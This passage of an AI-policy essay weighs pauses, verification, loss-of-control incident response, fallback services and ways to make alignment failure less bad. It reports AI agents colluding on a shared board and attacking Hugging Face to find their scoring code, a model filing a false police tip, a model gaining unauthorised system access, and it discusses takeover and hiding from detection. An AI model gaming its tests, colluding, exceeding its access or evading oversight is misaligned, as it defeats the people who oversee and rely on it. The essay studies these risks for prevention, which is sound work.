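How long an agreement lasts matters as much as how fast research moves. Alexander cites arms control as the closest precedent. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, but by his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement lasted two years on average, the 67% in the middle row would drop to 17%.

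A pause can also end because people believe in a solution that doesn't work. Suppose that each year there is a 5% rate of people accepting a false solution, a 10% rate of them accepting a real one, and a 5% rate of the agreement collapsing. If the pause has no end date, it ends with a real solution 50% of the time, a false one 25% of the time and a collapse 25% of the time. Better tests that halved the rate of false solutions would raise the chance of a real one to 57%, and so would halving the rate of collapse. This is one reason to develop tests and treaties together, and to decide before the pause what evidence would justify ending it.

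The constant rates are a simplification. Progress might come only after many years of groundwork, in which case short delays would be worth even less than the table indicates. The formula also treats every collapse of the treaty as the same kind of failure, though research done during the pause would remain afterward, as would any built-up capacity for rapid AI development.

### Can alignment research progress during a pause?

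Some critics think r is close to zero. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. He argues that there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections, and go on to the next problem, and nobody can work out in advance how to stop a flying saucer from crashing. He notes that people who wrote about AI risk in the 2000s imagined hand-written programs and did not foresee machine learning. In his view, researchers who stop building stronger systems would have nothing to learn from. He also expects trial and error to produce aligned AI without any pause.

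On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies by asking whether this method would work on Decker. He imagines that slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. The demons see no danger in their plan to copy him a million times and give the copies superhuman strength, because he has not tried to escape for months. Alexander argues that Decker would learn to behave while he was weak and rebel when he was strong.

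Alexander's real example is an OpenAI test from mid-2026. About 1,200 copies of the company's AI agents, which were supposed to work separately, set up a shared message board and planned how to cheat. Several hundred then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the code that scored them. Unlike aeroplanes, the agents could try to cheat on their own test, and they did so after going through alignment training. Alexander acknowledges evidence, though, that misbehaviour learnt on such tasks doesn't immediately spread to very different ones.

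This is a good reply to the claim that patching one fault after another will be enough. It is less useful for judging whether a pause would help, since a critic could accept the whole argument about the demons and still doubt that anyone can study a more capable AI before it exists. A commenter on Decker's post answers that doubt more directly by pointing out that the pause in AI 2040 comes late, when researchers already have very capable systems built by the same methods that would lead to superintelligence. They would have plenty of contact with the kind of system they need to understand, or something close to it.

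Decker's objection is therefore stronger against a halt that starts early. Researchers could still experiment on existing models, and the training methods that Anthropic's agents found on small models kept working on somewhat larger ones, which is some evidence that such work carries over to stronger models. But nobody has tested a jump as large as the one from today's models to a superintelligence, and even AI 2040 leaves a gap between the best human experts and the systems that come after them.

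### What delay costs if the leading plan would have worked

In the easy world, a halt gives up the benefits of advanced AI for as long as it lasts and adds no safety. AI 2040 gives up less than a full halt. It forecasts that the paused systems will still transform the economy, with growth of about 85% in 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. But the scenario is optimistic, and critics who do not expect superintelligence soon reject its premise. According to the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection is that there is no reason to sacrifice much to slow down something that is already slow.

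Delay also leaves other dangers in place. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that such dangers add 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of a global catastrophe. A ten-year delay then raises that chance by about 2 points in the easy and middle worlds. Those worlds have a combined probability of 60% in the earlier example, so the expected increase is 1.2 points. If the delay helped only in the case of a noticed failure, which has a probability of 20%, it would have to raise the chance of a good outcome there by at least 6 points to be worthwhile.

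That is the loss from a delay that happens in every world. A government that builds an off switch incurs it only if someone uses the switch. If there were a 10% chance of a false alarm in the easy and middle worlds, the expected loss would fall to 0.12 points, and a gain of 0.6 points in a noticed failure would offset it. This is the best argument for building the switch now and debating its use later. The argument holds only if people can tell a false alarm from a real one fairly well and the switch doesn't tempt anyone to misuse it.

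Whoever controls the chips controls a large part of the future economy, and would be tempted to abuse that power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of bad lock-in as medium even for their preferred scenario, and call central control of computing power a major risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that a multilateral agreement with the same rules for everyone would be harder to abuse than the alternative, in which one country wins the AI race and dictates terms.

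Alexander thinks critics exaggerate this danger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the proposed rules to those for addictive medicines, where factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. Ordinary phones and laptops would not need a licence, because training one frontier model would take some 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world. He accepts that banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a real drawback. AI 2040 includes a measure meant to compensate for this, which would force companies to publish their algorithms so that companies in several countries could build equally good systems. But a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

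The balance between countries would change too. In Forethought's account of the scenario, China's share of computing power grows from 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%, and public algorithms remove most of the American lead in software. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race, and Forethought fears this would probably lead to a single global dictator. Forethought still thinks AI 2040 reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. Someone who expected the leading plan to work would see less benefit, because there would be less takeover risk to reduce.

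### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The two governments had started to talk but were nowhere near an agreement of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from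 the talks mentioned it.

None of this keeps track of chips or limits what either country may build. An incident channel could still be valuable if a failure is noticed, since each government would need a quick way to tell the other what it had found. A public commitment to human control gives negotiators something to build on, although it doesn't specify who would check compliance.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. His recommended steps include a rule that AI companies use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Such a rule would provide some extra time even if nobody noticed that alignment had failed, because it applies whether or not anyone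 thinks the models are dangerous.

Other preparations need no treaty either. IFP, an American think tank, recommends government research programmes on verification, a fully verifiable data centre, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor another country's computing power without its cooperation. It also wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which would give the United States more time and bargaining power but might make China less willing to cooperate. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI accepts that security and innovation sometimes conflict, but thinks some useful policies don't force governments to choose between them. Verification research is a good candidate for such a policy, because it slows nobody down until a government uses the results.

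If the monitoring devices take one or two years to develop and people notice the alignment failure with six months to spare, a government could order its own companies to stop but would have no reliable way to check that its rival had done the same.

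## What helps once a misaligned AI is already out of control?

A misaligned AI could do serious damage before or even after governments agree to stop building such systems. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and people could get control back only at enormous cost, if at all. Response work prepares institutions for that situation. It doesn't depend on any alignment method, so in principle it keeps its value when the leading plan fails. If the plan fails unnoticed, an incident may be the first sign that anything is wrong.

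The work has five parts:

1. *Detection*: someone notices the incident and confirms that it is real.
2. *Decision*: someone with the authority to do so declares an emergency and tells companies, utilities and the public what to do.
3. *Limiting damage*: operators restrict or switch off whatever the system depends on.
4. *Restoration*: people make sure the threat is gone and bring services back.
5. *Learning*: they find out what went wrong and change the plans.

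### Matching the response to the incident

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) provides the most detailed framework for limiting damage and restoring services. It separates accidents from incidents in which an AI deliberately works against people. An accident might involve many automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, as in a stock market flash crash. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that are quick to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. Against a hostile AI, he recommends increasingly severe measures. More senior officials authorise each step, and nobody reverses a step until they have verified that doing so is safe.

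He also sorts responses by how much they disrupt:

| Class | What people shut down or restrict | Likely cost of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Limited, though the incident itself may still do damage |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots | Severe economic damage, perhaps broken supply chains |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including power | Catastrophic, with food, water and medical care disrupted for billions |

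A response is roughly proportionate if it does no more damage than the incident would do without it. By this rule, almost nothing justifies a Class 2 response, which Gruetzemacher reserves for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its future.

Restarting services too early can bring the problem back. After an accident, it may be enough to disable the feature that let the systems interact. After a hostile incident, people may be unable to confirm that the system is gone, and the only certain remedy may be to keep some restrictions indefinitely. Gruetzemacher also thinks speed alone is a poor measure of recovery, because a fast recovery that concentrates power could make the next incident harder to deal with.

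The framework deliberately leaves out detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher says that response should still work if both are poor. This is hard to accept, because officials have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose between a circuit breaker and a ladder. He also requires extremely high confidence before anyone uses Class 2 measures. He acknowledges that no single country could manage an incident spread across borders, but does not work out how countries would cooperate.

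### How long detection took in Philadelphia

A minor incident in 2026 gives some idea of how slow detection can be. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

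ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

Most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew. A law requiring companies to report incidents immediately would have saved at most nine days, while better searches of the company's own records could have saved many more. The police had the tip all along, but they didn't know that an AI had written it until Anthropic told them. Outsiders may often depend on the developer to tell them that an AI was involved.

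A more serious case took longer to find. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a security test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed the set of transcripts that contained this one. Staff found that set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside scrutiny helped uncover the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

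These cases show that a leading company can overlook its own model's actions for months, but they are weak evidence of how long a catastrophic incident would go undetected. The false tip did almost no harm, so nobody had much reason to look for it. If hospitals lost power, people would notice at once, even if they didn't know why. Gruetzemacher thinks detection may be considerably easier for extreme incidents. But a model trying to hide could take much longer to find than one that left its false statement in a police database.

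The false tip was also not a loss of control in the sense used here, since Anthropic could stop the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The incident is useful mainly as a test of whether a company routinely reviews what its models do and knows whom to call.

### Who decides that it is an emergency?

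RAND, an American research organisation, has studied that routine on a larger scale. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. The researchers recommend a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises, protected channels for whistleblowers, and possibly mandatory reporting.

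Someone also needs the authority to act. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when their feeds are full of false messages. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but naming them does not settle who would do what.

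One way to find out is to rehearse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the participants had to work out what it meant for national security and recommend a response. Officials can learn from an exercise like this which decisions they are unprepared to make, though not how a real AI would behave.

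### A registry of response plans

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' own plans concentrate on prevention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say which test results would lead them to strengthen safeguards or withhold a model. They say much less about how they would work with other organisations if prevention failed. In one of Mengesha's examples, no company's policy clearly specifies who should respond, or how, if a model is no longer under its developer's control but has not managed to improve itself.

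Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work like this:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios and the harms they could cause.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file "if-then" plans. A plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
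4. The participants rehearse, and the panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Suppose a cloud provider plans to disconnect a suspect AI system within an hour, while a hospital group that uses the same system plans on having a day to switch to paper records. Each plan is reasonable, but together they would leave the hospitals without a working system for most of a day. If both plans were in a registry, the organisations could find this conflict before an emergency.

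Such preparation is scarce mainly because the organisation that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a plan costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear 5%. Society gains $90 million overall, but the company loses $5 million. Companies also like to keep their options open, and a published trigger takes some of them away. People stop believing a trigger that is so sensitive it causes false alarms, but harm can build up unseen if it isn't sensitive enough.

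Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which a group had to contribute enough in total to avoid a catastrophe. When people didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. An AI company that doesn't know what others will do in a crisis has a similar reason to hold back. If-then plans could reduce that uncertainty even if people disagree about how likely the crisis is.

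To counter these incentives, Mengesha suggests giving companies with good plans better access to public computing resources or government contracts. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a declared trigger was met.

No one has tried the registry for AI, and the case for it rests largely on comparisons with nuclear safety and public health, which give it mixed support. The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, but Mengesha acknowledges that countries' capacity to carry out the regulations lags behind their promises. Companies might likewise file detailed plans that they could not or would not follow. Even so, testing a basic version would take few resources, since it needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

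### Does response work only against weak systems?

The main objection to all this is that people can respond to a limited system but not to one far more capable than they are. A superintelligence would expect people to respond and would wait to act until their response could no longer succeed.

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three last resorts for governments: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none is reliable and all could do enormous damage. This supports the objection, at least for a system that has already spread around the world.

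But an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause a disaster. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. An AI that disrupted the food supply, for example, could take control away from people without gaining any itself. Their definition is much broader than the one used here, so it shows only that catastrophes from such systems are possible, not that they are likely.

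The value of response work depends on how capable AI systems are when serious incidents happen. A few engineers can stop a weak enough system without a national plan, while nothing helps against a capable enough one. Between these extremes, a system can do great harm, and preparation could decide whether people stop it.

The earlier worked example gave emergency response a value of 1 percentage point in either kind of failure. Suppose that preparation adds 20 points to the chance of a good outcome when an incident falls in this middle range, and nothing otherwise. The 1 point then amounts to assuming that such an incident has a 5% chance of happening if the plan fails. Other assumptions give very different results:

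| Chance of a middle-range incident if the plan fails | Value given failure | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 11% | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 2.13 |

The total includes the small gain in the middle world, as before. Emergency response becomes as valuable as more of the leading research (1.00) at about 11%, and more than twice as valuable at 25%.

That chance depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. Suppose serious incidents happen at a rate of 10% a year while the most capable systems are in the middle range. The chance of at least one incident is about 18% if they take two years to pass through that range, but less than 1% if they take a month. Someone who expects a sudden leap to superintelligence is therefore right to put little effort into response work, while someone who expects gradual progress should put in much more. An agreement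 to halt development would also help, by keeping systems in the range where people can still respond.

### Could preparation extend the range?

Gruetzemacher thinks people can raise the upper limit of the range. He wants to find the scenarios in which regaining control would be impossible and change the world so that regaining it would be possible, though extremely costly. His examples include robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their permission, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand. Drawing on other work at RAND, he argues that people do not need to outwit a superintelligence if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. It would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people, which might fail or expose it.

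Hardening the world against AI takeover is more promising than a last resort, because people would do the work in advance. Unlike alignment, it would also protect against misuse. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a defence strong enough to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would work just as well if the superintelligence were obeying a terrorist or a company trying to seize power. Such a defence would therefore be valuable even in the easy world, where alignment succeeds.

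These defences are difficult to build because they have to cover everything that matters. Gruetzemacher calls for an exhaustive list of the assumptions that keep recovery possible. Small doubts about each assumption would add up, as they do for the conditions that the leading plan depends on, and a system that could find the weakest assumption might not need to exploit any other. An incomplete list would still help against less capable systems, which may not find what it leaves out, so this work probably extends the middle range somewhat without removing its upper limit.

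Physical safeguards also wouldn't help much if the failure went unnoticed and people had willingly handed the controls to an AI they trusted, because those people would keep renewing the robots' permission to work.

Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences will deter a misaligned AI from trying to take over. They may do so if the AI expects better chances later, but he notes that a system that knows its developer will soon replace it might take large risks, because it gains nothing by waiting.

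### Fallback capacity

Much of the harm from a large-scale response would come from switching off things people need. Fallback capacity, such as a manual procedure or a second supplier, reduces that harm and makes it easier for officials to act before they are certain.

Suppose a rogue system would do $20 billion of damage if nobody stopped it, and switching off the services it runs on would prevent all of that damage but cost $10 billion. Officials should act only if they think the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. If fallback capacity cuts the cost of the shutdown to $2 billion, they should act at anything over 10%. Early evidence about an AI incident will probably be weak, so the lower threshold could let officials act in time instead of waiting.

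Many organisations have no such fallback. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, observes that rules for AI mostly cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, and do not cover whether a service could carry on without it. A bank could use a model that meets all these rules and still have no rehearsed way to keep operating if the supplier withdrew it. About three quarters of British financial firms in a 2024 survey used AI, and many services may depend on the same few models without their operators knowing it.

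British financial regulators require firms to decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and to show that they can stay within that limit. Shelby argues that firms should apply this to AI as well, but warns that measuring downtime is not enough. For example, a model that approves loans may become less accurate as the bank's customers change. It still answers every application on time, so monitoring for downtime detects no problem. To catch this, the bank has to check whether the answers are right, and decide in advance how wrong they can be before it switches to the fallback.

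All of this is useful even if no AI ever escapes control, because suppliers also go bankrupt, networks fail and criminals attack hospitals. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, in which case a country's ability to absorb them will affect how much it gains from AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, want the United States to prepare in ways that help whatever course AI takes.

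In the worked example, emergency response has no value in the easy world, which is too low for this kind of work. Giving it half a point there would raise its total from 0.53 to 0.70. But ordinary fallback plans usually depend on most infrastructure still working. A bank's second AI supplier is no help if the government has disconnected both suppliers' data centres, so planners would have to pay separately for the more basic fallbacks that an extreme incident requires.

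### Would preparation make developers careless?

People sometimes take more risks when they are protected from the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. A company might release a doubtful model sooner if it believed the government could deal with any incident. A government might demand less of companies if it trusted its own emergency plans. Mengesha raises a related worry, that organisations could come to treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

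If preparation reduces the harm from each incident by 20%, moral hazard would have to make incidents 25% more common to cancel the benefit. If preparation halves the harm, incidents would have to become twice as common. Moral hazard is therefore most dangerous when a plan achieves little but inspires confidence. Response plans achieve least against the most capable systems, so a developer should give them almost no weight when deciding whether to build such a system.

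Neither Mengesha nor Gruetzemacher measures how developers would react to a public emergency plan. The effect may be small, since a company that bears only a fraction of the harm from an incident already has little to lose, and a plan doesn't change that much. The bonds Mengesha proposes would counter it by giving companies more to lose. Honest preparation could also make people more cautious. A minister who learns from an exercise that there is no reliable last resort has more reason to insist on prevention than one who assumes that someone can always shut the AI down.

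## Can a failure of alignment be made less bad?

Emergency plans and fallback services help only while people can still stop a misaligned AI. If they can't, the AI keeps whatever goals its training produced, and the future depends on those goals. Some writers propose influencing that future in advance by ruling out the worst kinds of failure, giving AI a milder character even if nobody can fully align it, or giving an AI that takes over a reason to leave people alone.

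Most of this work is useful only if the leading plan fails. People would have to do it before they knew whether they needed it, so, unlike a halt, it could help even if nobody noticed the failure.

### Ruling out the worst outcomes

The idea of making an alignment failure less bad comes mainly from people who give special weight to preventing suffering. They worry most about "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

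An AI could cause such suffering without being cruel. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) imagines one that spreads through space in pursuit of some unrelated goal, builds huge numbers of worker machines, and simulates the evolution of life to gather information. If the machines or the simulated creatures could suffer, an indifferent AI would have no reason to prevent it.

Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if, once control has failed, the AI causes less suffering than it would have without the measure. He suggests several:

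- *Backup goals*: the AI has a second, simpler and less ambitious goal, which takes over if its main goal fails certain safety criteria.
- *Dummy goals*: researchers test early systems on a goal that would do comparatively little harm if one of them unexpectedly became superintelligent.
- *Targeted safety work*: safety researchers concentrate on the type of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering.

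Gloor argues that avoiding the worst futures is easier than getting everything right, because it means ruling out only a small part of what could happen. For a very good future, the right people have to build the first superintelligence, describe good values, work out how to give the AI those values, and guard against many errors that are hard to foresee.

Tobias Baumann uses the broader term "worst-case AI safety" for all technical work against s-risks, including work on aligned AI. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he writes that such work is probably somewhat more tractable than alignment, but that the main difficulty may be getting any reliable guarantee about a powerful AI.

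If the leading plan failed because developers couldn't reliably give an AI any goal, they couldn't reliably give it a backup goal either. A backup is more promising if they could instil simple goals but not complicated human values. In a comment on Baumann's essay, Gloor later called most of his own 2016 ideas inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising alignment research.

Baumann's argument that the work is neglected is stronger. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI do what customers want, but hardly any to guard against astronomical suffering. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that AI governance has largely overlooked the problem too. One commenter objected that a general method for aligning AI would work for any goal, including preventing suffering. Baumann agreed that it could, but expects people to use it for other goals.

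### When almost succeeding is worse

Unlike an AI that wants only to make paperclips, the field's usual example of an arbitrary goal, an AI that has learned most of what people value might have a direct interest in creating minds. Gloor imagines an AI whose goal describes human-like beings and the conditions meant to be good for them. Because of a mistake, the conditions are miserable, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings. He calls this a "near miss" and thinks it may involve more suffering than a complete failure of control.

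The simplest such mistake is giving the reward the wrong sign. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI did this while researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, and the model learned to write the kind of text that raters were told to score lowest. The researchers noticed when training finished. A developer would probably catch such a crude error before releasing a powerful system, but a subtler one could be much harder to see.

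If near misses are worse than complete failures, alignment research could increase expected suffering before it reduces it. Without any research, few systems would come close enough to human values to miss narrowly, while perfect research would prevent misses altogether. Expected suffering would be greatest at some level of research in between, and nobody knows whether current research is below or above that level.

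Gloor argued in the comments that the worst failures would not arise if nobody tried to align AI. Baumann was less sure, replying that a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a by-product, or come into conflict with other AIs. He added that people are already trying to align AI, so it isn't clear whether extra effort makes a near miss more or less likely.

Baumann's second point matters more in practice. The leading plan already trains human values into AI, so the realistic choice is between doing this well and badly. The near-miss concern is therefore a better reason to look for specific dangerous errors than to do less alignment research. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists research into designs that reduce near-miss risks as one of the most robust targeted approaches.

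### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

Conflict between AI systems could also cause great suffering if one threatens what another cares about and then carries out the threat. A "surrogate goal" is an extra goal that people give an AI so that threats will target something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it the following year.

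*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market, as he would have before. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

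Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, his agent refuses 80% of threats, and Alice carries out a quarter of the threats it refuses. Without the surrogate goal, the threats Alice carries out cost Bob an average of 0.8 × 0.25 × $1,000 = $200 per threat she makes. If all her threats move to the surrogate goal, the ones she carries out cost him nothing. Alice gets what she wants as often as before, so she has no reason to object.

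In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes what a surrogate goal needs in order to work. Alice must believe that the agent really has the goal. The goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive to her. If it makes them more attractive, it invites extortion, and if it makes them less attractive, Alice might punish Bob for adopting it by targeting something he really cares about. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. Finally, the goal should not affect the agent's behaviour when there are no threats.

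Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas. They then tested whether language models gave in to the first two equally often, using three main methods:

1. *Prompting*: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
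2. *Fine-tuning*: they trained the model to respond to both threats in the same way.
3. *Three separate steps*: one prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, a second translated it into the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the translation, without mentioning surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. The researchers also tested the models in 1,216 scenarios where they could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed behaviour by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9%.

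These results show that developers can get a language model to treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that a threatener would believe the model does so and switch targets, because the threats came from written scenarios rather than an agent trying to win. The models were from around 2024 and could only give in or refuse. Real negotiations allow many other responses, and it may be unclear which response to a surrogate threat matches a given response to an ordinary one.

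Surrogate goals also require an AI that adopts the goals people give it, so they would help little if every advanced AI were misaligned. They are better suited to a partial failure, in which some developers have aligned systems that must bargain with misaligned ones.

### Shaping an AI that nobody controls

If people can neither align AI nor keep misaligned AI out of power, they may still care what that AI is like. Forethought's *Project Ideas* therefore suggests nudging such systems towards better dispositions. One of its top suggestions is to study how training generalises and what "personalities" AIs develop, in order to find properties that are easy to influence.

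One way to make a failure less bad might be to remove spite, a desire to frustrate others for its own sake. It is hard to think of a situation in which people would want a powerful AI to be spiteful, and removing one bad trait may be easier than giving an AI a full set of good values. Anthropic's experiment with stories about well-behaved AIs is somewhat encouraging. The training made blackmail much rarer without eliminating it, so a model can evidently improve a good deal and still be misaligned. But emergent misalignment suggests that bad traits may come together, in which case developers who fail to remove one may also fail to remove the rest.

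It is less clear whether an AI's goals should be easy to satisfy. Gloor notes that an AI with modest goals may be easier to bargain with, and it might accept a compromise where a more ambitious one would fight. But he also points out that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has few resources to spare for anything else, while one that wants only to protect a single paperclip could devote a galaxy to research and simulations, some of which might involve suffering. Modest goals could therefore make the outcome better or worse.

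No experiment has shown that a trait instilled today would survive once an AI could modify itself or design its successors. An AI that disliked spite might choose to stay that way, but an AI might also discard a trait that interfered with its other goals.

### Could people pay an AI to spare them?

A stranger proposal is to give a misaligned AI a reason to spare humanity even after it has won. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, sets out a version that relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is being tested:

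1. In some possible worlds, people solve alignment and eventually control vast resources in space.
2. They use a small part of those resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations are so realistic that an AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one.
3. If a simulated AI lets people live freely on Earth, and commits itself to this before trying to find out whether it is in a simulation, the simulators give it ten real planets. Otherwise it gets at most a computer to run on.
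4. An AI that takes over in the real world knows that it might be in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare people too.

Suppose the AI values every planet equally and thinks there is a probability q that it is in such a simulation. If sparing people costs it one planet in the real world, it should spare them when

10q > 1 − q,

which means whenever q is above about 9%. Matolcsi says this is essentially "acausal trade", in which parties that cannot communicate each act on what they expect the other to do. People in the lucky worlds pay to save people in the unlucky ones.

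The AI could lose much more than one planet by sparing people. Matolcsi estimates that if doing so delayed its expansion into space by a year, it could lose up to one part in 100 million of everything within its reach. To make up for this on average, people with a 1% chance of solving alignment would have to offer about a millionth of their resources in the worlds where they succeeded. If their chance were one in a billion, they would have to offer ten times what they had.

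Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the chance may be far smaller than that. If success depended on 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, it would happen about once in 4 × 10²² tries, and the survivors could hardly offer enough in trade to get back a single star. Matolcsi replies that the relevant chance is that any roughly similar civilisation succeeds, not just ours from its present position. But if alignment is impossible for everyone, no civilisation will be in a position to offer the trade.

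Commenters also objected that people today can't bind their descendants, who may see no reason to pay for a danger that has passed. One commenter compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour the vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money.

The other objection is that a misaligned AI that has taken over could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it can safely ignore people. If AI wins far more often than humanity does, it can run far more simulations. The commenter thought ordinary bargaining would then give humanity a share in proportion to its chance of winning, which might keep people alive for a billion years or only for one. Matolcsi replied that the first AI to take over may not reason like an ideal bargainer, and that many simulations might persuade an AI that doesn't.

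He admits that the AI might ignore the argument, or kill many people while taking over. His proposal takes little effort to think about now, but it depends on how an unknown mind would reason about other possible worlds, which current experiments can hardly test. It gives us reason to doubt that a takeover would certainly kill everyone, but it is a poor justification for accepting a higher risk of takeover.

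A related but more practical idea applies to AI that people still control. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for giving AI systems what they want when those wants are easy to satisfy. It compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog, which may work harder for food while its trainer is watching but be less helpful when the trainer can't see it. This could matter for the leading plan, because AI agents may do alignment research that people can't follow closely. Developers could try satisfying current models' preferences and see whether their behaviour changes, which they can't do with promises from a distant future.

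### Same probabilities, different priorities

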